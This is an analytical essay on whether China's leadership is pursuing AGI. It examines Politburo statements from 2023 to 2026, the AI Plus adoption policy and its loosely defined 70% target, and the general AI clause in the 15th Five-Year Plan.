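On 28 April 2023 the Politburo held one of its regular meetings on the economy. The official account included a sentence that had not appeared in any earlier account of these meetings: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. The members wanted officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI"), create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. The sentence came directly after one about electric cars, charging points and the power grid.

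In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer takes this as a turn towards serious long-term AGI ambitions. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can mean merely general-purpose AI, and that the members may mostly have had large language models in mind because the meeting took place a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Believer responds that almost everyone who discussed AI that spring was talking about AGI. Even if the term can also mean general-purpose AI, the Believer argues, the members would surely have considered human-level AI before putting such a phrase into the record of a major meeting.

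Readers at the time tended to understand it that way. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI and linked it to the excitement over ChatGPT, though it described AGI only as a more powerful version of existing technology. Zheshang Securities' *政治局会议有哪些值得关注* (2023), a commentary the Chinese stockbroker sent to clients on the day of the meeting, defined the term as machines that think like people and, like people, can do many kinds of work. The broker then recommended seven areas for investment, including smart cars, smart household appliances and smart care for the elderly, so it apparently expected a policy on AGI to improve everyday products. Some of the officials who approved the sentence may also have associated AGI with both human-like machines and better everyday products.

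The best textual evidence for ChinaTalk's Skeptic is an article that *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a couple of months later. It referred to the Politburo meeting, distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI that can handle several tasks, and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages. The Skeptic concludes that nobody in the leadership compound is "feeling the AGI".

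That claim goes further than the article supports. AGI researchers often introduce their subject by contrasting specialised with general AI, and a technology in its early stages can still develop further. The *Economic Daily*, explaining the same Politburo sentence, gave a much more ambitious definition that included autonomy and creativity. The Party's newspapers therefore did not convey a single agreed meaning for the term in 2023, even if the Party had one.

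The Believer can counter this article with a later one. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and he called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". "Strong AI" is an old name for something close to AGI, so Gao's language resembles that of an American who believes in the race. Gao also headed Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute that depends on the government's enthusiasm for AI. His article shows that someone with access to the leadership thinks in these terms, but not that the leadership agrees with him.

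Soon after the meeting, Heide proposed a reading between the Believer's and the Skeptic's. He saw a clear shift in policy towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building, after years in which Chinese planners had rarely mentioned general systems. His reading explains the sentence best. ChatGPT had shown that one large model could do many jobs, no Chinese company had matched it, and the Politburo told officials to take the technology seriously. Its members need not have believed that such models would soon surpass people.

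### The follow-up to the 2023 sentence

Politburo statements of this kind are short because lower bodies are supposed to supply the detail, so the documents that follow are a good guide to how much the leaders meant. They can be compared with the 2017 plan, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed within months with a three-year action plan that set measurable targets. The action plan was one of several documents that filled in the State Council's outline, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

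If the Politburo had decided in 2023 to pursue AGI, one would expect similar documents about AGI within a year or so, and eventually a national project to build it.

| Expected after a decision to pursue AGI | What appeared |
|---|---|
| State Council plan for general AI | None in public; its main AI policy, in August 2025, was AI Plus, which concerns adoption |
| Ministry plan with demanding targets | A funding round in which general AI shared the list with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces |
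| Provincial and city measures | Programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong |
| Explanation in Party newspapers | Two definitions of differing ambition |
| Politburo study session | None on AI for two years; the account of the next one does not mention general AI |
| National project that concentrates chips and researchers | None that ChinaTalk could identify by early 2025 |

The ministry's funding round is the most informative entry. According to the Skeptic, the round's projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each by 2025, about 1% of the size of the 100,000-processor clusters American companies were building by then. A ministry that thought it had orders to win a race to AGI would hardly have chosen such a low target, though private companies were free to build on a larger scale.

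Local governments did more. In one of its two documents, the city of Beijing called the need for computing power "urgent". City officials planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to give developers subsidised compute. They recruited nine founding members for a similar partnership on data and promised to support research on reasoning, agents, and routes to general AI other than large language models. Heide noticed that the city also wanted work on "intent alignment", or methods to make a model do what people intend. These are sensible measures for a city that wants to be good at large models. The Believer correctly points out that local plans with such alternative research routes cover more than chatbots. The Skeptic answers that the applications the plans list are mostly healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

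The national government acted fastest on the last part of the Politburo's sentence, which concerned risk. Regulators had published draft rules for generative AI two weeks before the meeting and issued the final version in July. Baidu, the search company, demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for the rules and a licence before opening it to the public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic calls this "speed-walking with a leash". The rules are also evidence against a race in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, in which a country avoids rules that hold its developers back.

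ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case overall, especially about government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. It added that the question treats China as a single actor when company founders, officials and investors want different things. It also warned that its verdict applied to early 2025 and could change if the government began to centralise resources. A shortage of advanced chips might also explain the missing follow-up, since officials may have put off a larger programme until they could equip it. But a shortage would not have prevented the State Council from writing a plan.

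### The second study session, April 2025

Xi returned to AI at the Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised investors with a model close to the best American ones. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* sets the official account beside an English translation. The account's headline contains the two main instructions, 坚持自立自强 (persist in self-reliance) and 突出应用导向 (emphasise applications). Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture.

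Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had made a leap but that the country was still weak in basic theory and core technologies. The State Council had identified the same weaknesses in 2017. Xi then discussed research and chips, followed by industrial uses, government support and education, risks, and international cooperation.

His sentence about winning most supports the American claim. He said China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. CSIS translates the phrase as "take the lead and gain an advantage". *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has "seize this critical moment and win superiority", which sounds more threatening. The disputed word, *youshi* (优势), is the ordinary Chinese word for an advantage.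 CSET itself translates it as "advantages" earlier in the same account, where Xi wants to make full use of the *youshi* of China's system for mobilising national resources, so CSIS's version is safer. *Xianji* (先机) does mean an early opportunity, so Xi clearly wanted China to move early. But he was talking about a lead in the field of AI, and neither translation suggests an advantage that would let China subdue other countries.

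In 2023 the Politburo wanted officials to "attach importance to" general AI. In 2025 Xi used his strongest verb for high-end chips and basic software, which he wanted China to concentrate its forces and conquer (集中力量攻克). He also invoked the "new national system" (新型举国体制), the Party's name for state-led mobilisation behind a technology, modelled on the programme that built China's atomic bomb and first satellite. If Xi's 2025 remarks describe a crash programme, it is one to end China's dependence on American hardware. China would want its own chips whichever of the three aims it had.

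In *China's AI Strategy*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute reads the session as a choice of diffusion over invention. He argues that Chinese policymakers care about adopting AI quickly and on a large scale, while Americans worry about AGI. He supports this with reports from the annual meeting of the legislature, where some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but by 2024 most regarded AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economy. He quotes at length from Xi's remarks on industry, policy support and foreign cooperation, but omits the paragraph that fits his argument least well, which is about taking the lead through basic theory and high-end chips. Selective quotation like this helps explain how Loke and Triolo, in DigiChina's collection, drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same short text.

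Rinehart also recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a Washington event how Xi could tolerate even a slight American lead if he were listening to what American laboratories say about transforming the economy. The panel mostly left the question unanswered. Xi may not believe the laboratories, or he may believe them and have decided that chips must come first. The account of April 2025 is compatible with either explanation.

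### Where AI ranks among the Party's priorities

Xi's general speeches and the Politburo's economic meetings are a better guide than AI study sessions to how AI compares with the leaders' other concerns, because a session about AI naturally makes it look important.

In his report to the Party Congress of October 2022, Xi named AI once, as the second of seven "growth engines", after information technology and before biotechnology, new energy, new materials, advanced equipment and environmental industries. He also named it once in his 2017 report, when he called for merging the internet, big data and AI with the real economy. By contrast, in 2022 he called high-quality development the first task in building a modern country, gave national security its own chapter, and made self-reliance in science and technology a central aim. He described employment as the most basic part of people's livelihood.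 The 2022 report came out a month before ChatGPT, so it can't show how the leaders have ranked AI since.

| Later occasion | How AI appears | What comes before it or beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2025 | One clause about speeding up AI Plus | Stable jobs, companies and markets; incomes; help for struggling firms |
| Xi's speech to senior officials, January 2026 | Named once, as an example of changing conditions | The fall in population is the parallel example; industry, domestic demand and welfare each get more space |
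| Politburo meeting, April 2026 | One sentence on AI Plus, the intelligent economy and governance | Self-reliance, demand and jobs |
| Politburo meeting, July 2026 | Nearly the same sentence | Consumption, infrastructure and basic research |

The first of these meetings took place on the same day as the study session on AI, a few weeks into the tariff dispute. In Xinhua's account, the members' main concern was to keep the economy steady under "external shocks". AI Plus appears near the end of a paragraph on helping companies.

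The January 2026 speech is useful evidence because Xi was instructing the ministers and provincial leaders who would carry out the new five-year plan. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reported that he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the birth of the internet. East China Normal University's *数学科学学院党员学习材料* (2026), a study pack for Party members, reprints the text of the speech that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in April. "Epoch-making" does not appear in that text, but *Qiushi* often prints edited versions of speeches, so he may well have said it. In the printed text, Xi says in one sentence that AI represents a technological revolution that brings both opportunities and hidden dangers, then turns to the falling birth rate. Later he tells officials not to rush into fashionable new industries and abandon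 the old ones.

The July 2026 meeting covered an even wider range of business, including pig prices, unpaid bills to companies and unsafe reservoirs, according to Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议 决定召开二十届五中全会 分析研究当前经济形势和经济工作 中共中央总书记习近平主持会议* (2026). The members wanted more help for people who have trouble finding work and better protection for those in casual jobs, but the account doesn't connect either with AI. If the leaders expected machines to do most office work within a few years, one might expect them to mention it when discussing employment.

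Word counts are limited evidence, because economic meetings are the wrong place to look for military strategy and accounts of Politburo meetings are too formulaic to convey alarm. But the texts consistently place self-reliance and stability among the general principles at the top, and AI lower down, among the means of achieving growth. The leaders regard AI as one of their most important technologies, but there is no sign in these speeches that they think it will decide everything else.

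### Since the 2025 session

The Politburo does not appear to have devoted another study session to AI between April 2025 and early December 2026. A session on 30 January 2026 covered the related subject of "future industries". CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* contains the official account, in which Xi speaks of seizing the high ground in science and industry and of following the lead of companies, but does not mention AI. A session on defence just before 1 August 2026 was partly about AI. World Journal's *建軍99年 習近平推進AI智能軍事體系 加強無人技術作戰應用* reports that Xi wanted to expand military use of unmanned, intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligentized" military system. This is further evidence of interest in military AI, which need not involve AGI.

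The State Council under Premier Li Qiang has been more active. It held its own study session on AI on 11 February 2026, at which Li called for breakthroughs across the whole technology chain and for wide use of AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). The legislature then approved a five-year plan that mentions "general AI", the first high-level use of the term since 2023.

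Xi's fullest public statement on AI is his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His first point was about growth, and in it he called AI a new engine of the world economy and encouraged open-source development. His second was about risk, and in it he demanded that AI always remain under human control. He did not mention AGI, but near the beginning he asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. Near the end he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (失控).

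He had used similar language in January. The longer version of his remarks on future industries, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi 2026), includes technology running out of control among the new risks that officials must prepare for, although he was discussing advanced technologies in general. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that anyone who worries about losing control of AI must already believe that it could become enormously powerful. That inference is reasonable, and it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders see AI only as a tool for factories. It does not make a race more likely, because a leader who fears losing control of a technology has a reason to be careful with it, unless he fears a rival's version more.

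Instructions to officials have meanwhile become more cautious about spending. On 9 October 2026 the Party and the State Council issued joint guidelines on "new productive forces". Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, but also warn against blind investment and threaten to hold officials accountable if it causes major losses. The risk to their careers from spending too freely encourages officials to back safe projects over a gamble on AGI, whereas a crash programme would penalise them for failing to build it.

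A week later, on 16 October, Xi inspected computing facilities in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. According to World Journal's *習近平赴內蒙古考察 要求搞好「算力中心」建設*, he told officials to finish a national computing network on schedule and turn China's advantage in computing power into an advantage in development. Data centres can train frontier models as well as run office software, so his interest in them is consistent with more than one aim, though the uses he mentioned were economic. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* reports that a State Council meeting chaired by Li on the same day called AI a "key variable" for the future and wanted practical applications to drive innovation.

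But the Singapore newspaper also reports that the Commerce Ministry proposed that day to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, and began requiring companies to register such exports in advance. Technology that developers have already released as open source or described in academic papers is exempt. The ministry said attackers could use the technologies against critical infrastructure and defence systems. Rendall and colleagues had counted the absence of such controls as a sign that no race was under way. The proposal is a small step because it exempts open models, but a country holding back its best methods would start with a step like this.

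Senior leaders continued to tell foreigners that AI should benefit everyone. On 13 October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told a group of foreign executives and scholars that China wanted to develop, apply and govern AI for all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes an earlier promise by Ding that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", which the Believer dismisses as diplomacy. Remarks to foreign investors are weak evidence for either side.

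In early December 2026, the Politburo had not yet held its last meeting of the year. The Business Times' *China set to map out 2027 economic plans under US tech curbs* (2026) reports that economists expected the meeting to stress self-sufficiency in technology, after Washington tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips in November.

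## The AI Plus policy

China's main national policy on AI is about using it. On 26 August 2025 the government released the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), better known as the AI Plus opinions. Officials had used the slogan "AI Plus" since the 2024 annual government report, according to *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026). The slogan echoes "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for moving everyday business online. Geopolitechs points out that AI was only the eleventh item in that policy.

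### What the State Council wants

The State Council named six fields for AI: science and technology, industry (including farming and services), consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Many of its instructions to officials are about promoting everyday uses, such as farm robots, virtual teachers, health assistants, companionship for the elderly and AI checks on bids for public contracts.

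By 2027, the State Council wants AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with all six fields, and smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to have an adoption rate above 70%. By 2030, it wants that rate to exceed 90% and the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, but it sets no percentage for this goal.

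The Chinese text does not use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, whose translation is often disputed, or mention superintelligence, the United States or the armed forces. Leaving out the armed forces is a change from 2017, when the State Council made civil-military integration one of its main tasks, but it is weak evidence of military aims because the military makes its own plans. The closest reference to defence is a line about using AI to maintain and "shape" national security, in a paragraph on policing, workplace safety and disaster relief.

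Some passages are consistent with a government that cares about frontier AI. The State Council wants more basic research, new model architectures, several technical routes explored at once, and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also puts science first among the six fields and hopes AI will speed up major discoveries. In the argument for decisive strategic advantage, the leader pulls away once AI takes over AI research. However, the State Council writes about research in general, and it suggests pairing AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G.

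In the English translation of the 2027 goal, China will "take the lead in achieving" the integration, which may wrongly suggest a contest with other countries. The Chinese word, *shuaixian* (率先), means to be the first to do something. The Taiwanese financial site cnyes paraphrased the goal as AI merging with these six fields first, presumably before the rest of the economy. Either reading is possible, but there is no mention of a rival in the goal.

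### What the 70% measures

People often report the 2027 target as a share of industries or sectors. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, wrote that "AI applications in six priority areas will have more than 70 percent adoption". China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) more accurately gave the target as the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents".

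The policy calls for the adoption rate of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率) to pass 70%. It is easy to misapply this percentage to the six fields, because the goal for those fields is in the same sentence. Terminals are devices, which the State Council lists elsewhere as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

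The State Council did not say what the 70% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs assumed it meant people, and predicted that AI would become a daily necessity for over 70% of the population. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, noted after the release that there was no guidance on how to measure the rate.

A hypothetical county has 10,000 adults and 100 factories. Every adult owns one phone and replaces it every four years, so shops sell 2,500 phones a year. In the first year that AI phones are available, they make up 70% of sales, or 1,750 phones. Twelve factories use AI in production.

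| What the county counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI phones among phones sold this year | 1,750 ÷ 2,500 | 70% |
| AI phones among phones in use | 1,750 ÷ 10,000 | 17.5% |
| Factories that use AI | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |

If officials count sales, the county has reached 70%, although 88 of its factories have not changed at all. The ordinary replacement of phones and cars might largely meet the national target, so the target suggests much less urgency than it would if it referred to a share of industries. In that case, Beijing would be aiming to put AI into most of its economy within about two years, which would suggest extraordinary urgency.

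### How officials carry it out

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, coordinates the policy. The State Council told provinces and ministries to adapt it to their own conditions. Most of the policy's verbs are "support", "encourage", "explore" and "promote", the same permissive language that Sun and colleagues found in other central documents. Under the policy, governments can provide long-term capital, buy AI products and share investors' risks. They should also tolerate failed trials and build national "pilot bases", where companies test products after the laboratory stage and before full production.

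Much of the state support predates the opinions. In June 2025, RAND listed an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing power, and local pilot zones.

Ministries then wrote plans for their own fields, including manufacturing and education. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its partners, calls for manufacturers to use three to five general-purpose large models and for 1,000 benchmark companies that others can copy. CSET notes that the plan's appendices give unusually detailed guidance on deploying models in industries such as aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors.

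The software plan of September 2026 is more openly competitive. An official at the industry ministry called AI a historic chance for Chinese software to "overtake by changing lanes" (换道超车), according to People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026). The ministry wants internationally influential open-source communities and a stronger position at the top of the global value chain by 2030. This is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI, with the software market as its goal.

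Local governments have set higher targets than the national ones. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government set a target of over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and over 80% by 2027. In July 2026 the city's five-year AI plan added targets of over 90% by 2030 and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Chinese officials often promise to beat targets to please their superiors, which is easier when nobody has defined what the target measures.

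### Results by late 2026

Official figures show fast growth in AI use, but they come from several bodies that count different things. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reported the China Internet Network Information Center's figures on users and manufacturers. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, counted factories and industrial uses. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gave the National Data Administration's totals for tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that models process. Eastmoney's *我国AI原生办公智能体月访问量超2000万次* (2026) gave the figure for office agents.

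| Measure | Figure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People using generative AI | Over 700 million, about half the population |
| Larger manufacturers using AI | Over 30% |
| "Excellence-level" smart factories, the second-highest of four grades | Over 500 |
| Industrial uses of Chinese chips and models | Over 1,000, in 20 industries |
| Tokens processed per day, March | Over 140 trillion |
| Tokens processed per day, June | Over 175 trillion (CCID) or over 500 trillion (*People's Daily*) |
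| Visits to AI office agents | Over 20 million a month |

None of these figures is the rate that the State Council wants above 70%. China looks fairly close to the target if chatbot users count, and much further away if only companies count. It may be extremely far away if only agents count. Even if each of the 20 million monthly visits to office agents came from a different person, the visitors would be less than 1.5% of the population, though this count leaves out agents built into phones and other software.

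The token figures are even harder to interpret. Daily use rose about 1,400-fold between early 2024 and March 2026, but two official sources give figures for June that differ almost threefold, perhaps because they include different services. An analyst told *Global Times* that producing a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article. Token counts therefore measure how much processing the models do, and a country's total could double because people there make more short dramas.

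The better evidence of benefit is local and modest. In Liaoning province, an AI agent that routes calls to a public service hotline cut response times by 30%, according to the same *Global Times* report. An NDRC official said that AI-related industry passed one trillion yuan in 2025 and would probably grow by more than 30% in 2026. Those figures measure AI companies' sales and don't show whether their customers became more productive.

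### Doubts about delivery

In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati describes the 70% and 90% figures as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. She doubts that the effort will succeed, because local governments are short of cash, many AI companies struggle to make a profit, and state-owned enterprises and government offices are often too rigid to reorganise their work around a new tool. She would judge the policy by output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots installed.

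Some of the waste is already visible. The Guardian's *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up* (2026) reported a state-linked institute's estimate that China was using only 32% of its AI data centre capacity. A research director at China Telecom, a state-owned operator, compared parts of the industry to the property sector, where developers built first and looked for buyers later. Idle data centres also complicate the argument that a compute shortage explains everything China does, although the idle chips may be too weak or scattered to train frontier models.

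The United States Studies Centre credits an earlier industrial plan, Made in China 2025, with helping China lead the world in electric vehicles, railway equipment and renewable energy, but judges its record in aviation and chips to be mixed. AI Plus is harder to deliver in one respect, because it requires millions of offices, farms and workshops to change how they work, whereas a car industry needs only a few dozen good manufacturers.

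The AI Plus policy could also cause problems if it succeeds. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer worries that local governments will waste money on duplicate projects, but he thinks the harder problem would be AI spreading faster than society could adapt. Students who start a degree at 18 might find their field transformed by 22, and unemployed science and engineering graduates would threaten the stability that the Party prizes. The State Council has told officials to assess the risk to employment and steer investment towards uses that create jobs. If unemployment rose sharply, the Party might well slow the policy down. Chinese technical experts are also studying emotional dependence on AI companions, although the State Council wants more companionship apps.

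### Benefits now

Julian Gewirtz, who used to run China and Taiwan policy on the US National Security Council, told the Guardian that Beijing is "intently focused" on what it can gain from using AI, including in defence, today and over the next few years. He also warned against assuming that the Party believes AGI is imminent. Chan gave Congress a similar account of policymakers' goals. Months before the opinions appeared, the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* joked that the slogan meant "AI + literally anything but AGI".

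The AI Plus opinions strongly support the first part of Gewirtz's reading. Their omission of AGI is weaker evidence for the second part, since a policy on adoption might leave it out whatever its drafters expected. The passage on jobs is better evidence. In it, the State Council planned training courses and risk assessments but, like the Politburo at its economic meetings, gave no sign of expecting machines to replace most office workers soon.

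It did write, however, that AI would bring "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and profound changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, the relations of production include who owns the means of production and who works for whom, so this is a large claim. The claim may be sincere, or it may be the kind of ceremonial language used in important documents.

Gewirtz was speaking in January 2026, and he added that Beijing could interpret its ambition to lead in AI differently within a year. There are some signs that it has begun to. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the purely economic reading became harder to sustain after the new five-year plan listed general AI separately from large models. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten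 human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some may take this as the journal's own view and that the journal did not call for slowing down. The warning is still hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody senior takes such an explosion seriously.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing is combining AI adoption with the pursuit of AGI rather than choosing between them. That is possible, since the same data centres and engineers can serve both. But part of its evidence is a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty, and his company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells computing power.

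### Diffusion as a route to power

Emphasizing adoption could also be a strategy for overtaking the United States. American Affairs cautions Americans against dismissing this emphasis as settling for second best, and suggests that the Chinese state sincerely holds its own theory of how countries compete in AI.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely grows fastest over the long run. The more familiar view is that a country rises by inventing a new technology first and monopolising the profits of the new industry. Ding considers general-purpose technologies the most important kind because they raise productivity across many industries, though this takes decades. Spreading them, he argues, depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians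 who can adapt the technology to each trade than on a few brilliant inventors.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had distinguished scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines, and mechanisation spread further there. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the third, in the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which he attributes largely to the wider spread of computers through the American economy.

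Three cases are too few to establish a law, and AGI might break the pattern. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that adopted them, but an AI that could do an engineer's job might do much of the work of installing itself. The inventor's head start would then matter more, and the supply of human technicians would matter less. Ding's argument is most persuasive if AI remains a tool that people must learn to use, which is how the State Council treats it.

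If he is right, AI Plus is a more serious bid for national power than any single laboratory. It may also be a response to weakness. An essay in China Leadership Monitor finds that China faces a large "AI implementation gap" between new advances and their use across the economy. According to cnyes, the NDRC has acknowledged similar problems, including suppliers that fail to find customers and difficulty with the "last mile" of deployment. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that Americans who fear China's advantages often mistake ambitions in central policy documents for achievements.

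Even complete success would be unlikely to produce decisive strategic advantage by itself. Suppose AI made China's economy grow three percentage points a year faster than America's, which would be an astonishing result. After 20 years, the ratio of China's economy to America's would be about 1.8 times what it was at the start, and a tenfold increase would take about 78 years. China would be much richer and better armed, but its rivals would have decades to copy its methods, form alliances and protect their nuclear forces. Britain was the leading industrial power for much of the nineteenth century and still could not dictate to France or Russia.

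AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a country can pull decisively ahead only with a breakthrough it can defend. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that even AGI would give a country such a lead, because competitors would replicate it. AI Plus spreads known technology through factories and hospitals, which is even easier to imitate.

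Diffusion could matter more in combination with superintelligence. One obstacle to turning a lead in AI into domination is manufacturing the weapons the AI designs. A country whose factories already ran on AI and robots could do this faster than one with better models but weaker manufacturing. To exploit that advantage, Beijing would also need a programme to obtain superintelligence before its rivals, and the AI Plus opinions do not set one up.

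## General AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The AI Plus opinions left out general AI, but the 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed about six months later and covers 2026 to 2030, includes one twelve-character clause on it: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Some readers took this clause as a declaration that China had joined the race to AGI. How much it means depends largely on the rest of the plan, where the drafters used much stronger verbs for other goals.

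### From recommendations to plan

The Central Committee met from 20 to 23 October 2025 and adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan after Xi Jinping explained the draft. Xi called the recommendations the programme document (纲领性文件) for the next five years in a speech reprinted in 北京市教育委员会's *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026), a study pack for officials in Beijing's education department.

The State Council then wrote the full plan. The Politburo discussed it on 27 February 2026 (encyclopedia entry, *15th Five-Year Plan*), and the State Council submitted its draft to the legislature on 5 March (LexisNexis, *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline*, 2026). A week later, the legislature approved both the plan and a new law on how the government makes and carries out such plans (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026).

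The text changed little during that week. The draft hosted by NPC Observer (2026) lacks a few phrases from the final version, such as a mention of geothermal energy, a promise to legislate for the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis, and a line about tolerating failure in basic research. The consultancy Trivium China commented on the general AI clause on 6 March in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), so the clause was already in the draft.

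The clause on general AI does seem to be newer than the Central Committee's October recommendations. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which would be wrong if the recommendations had used the term. The recommendations already contained the plan's strongest language on technology, including "extraordinary measures" for chips and the aim of seizing the commanding heights of AI's industrial uses. Apparently, the Party's leaders set the direction on chips and adoption, and government drafters added general AI when they filled in the detail. The clause is still official policy, because the Politburo saw the plan before it went to the legislature.

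Schaefer's word "first" needs some qualification. The Politburo used the same term in April 2023, but in an account of a meeting rather than a policy document, so she can still be right. The State Council's 2017 AI plan is a bigger problem for her claim, because it was a major policy document and listed the theory of general AI among its research topics. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* made this objection. Her claim holds only if the 2017 phrase meant general-purpose AI, or if an entry in a list of research topics is too minor to count.

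Another participant in that discussion replied that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the plan. That is a good reason to look at its targets.

### The binding targets

The plan has 20 main indicators, of which eight are binding (约束性) and the rest "anticipatory" (预期性). The government commits to meeting a binding target and holds officials responsible for it. An anticipatory target is closer to a forecast that the government hopes companies and markets will fulfil. The table, which uses the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, gives all three innovation indicators and three of the binding ones.

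| Indicator | Starting point | Target for 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in research and development spending | 9.1% in 2025 | Over 7% a year | Anticipatory |
| High-value patents per 10,000 people | 16 | Over 22 | Anticipatory |
| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% in 2024 | 12.5% | Anticipatory |
| Average schooling of working-age people | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | Binding |
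| Fall in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | 17.7% over the last five years | 17% over five years | Binding |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | About 725 million tonnes | Binding |

The other binding targets cover non-fossil energy, air quality, water quality, forests and energy production. None of the 20 concerns AI, chips or computing power. A governor could be penalized for missing a water quality target, but there is no equivalent target for general AI.

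The digital target also gives some idea of what the planners expect from AI. Core digital industries must grow about 3% a year faster than the rest of the economy to rise from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5% in six years. Planners who expected AGI to transform production before 2030 would presumably have chosen a higher figure. But Chinese planners often set targets that they expect to beat. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, that China has tended to "under promise, over deliver" on clean energy.

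### The clause in its paragraph

The clause on general AI is in chapter 12, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. The paragraph containing it begins with faster breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies. The plan then calls for better model architectures, closer coordination among the makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications, and more efficient ways to train and run models. The sentence that mentions general AI encourages innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), AI agents, and AI for robots and swarms, and ends with the exploration of general AI. The next sentence is about developing general-purpose large models and industry-specific models side by side.

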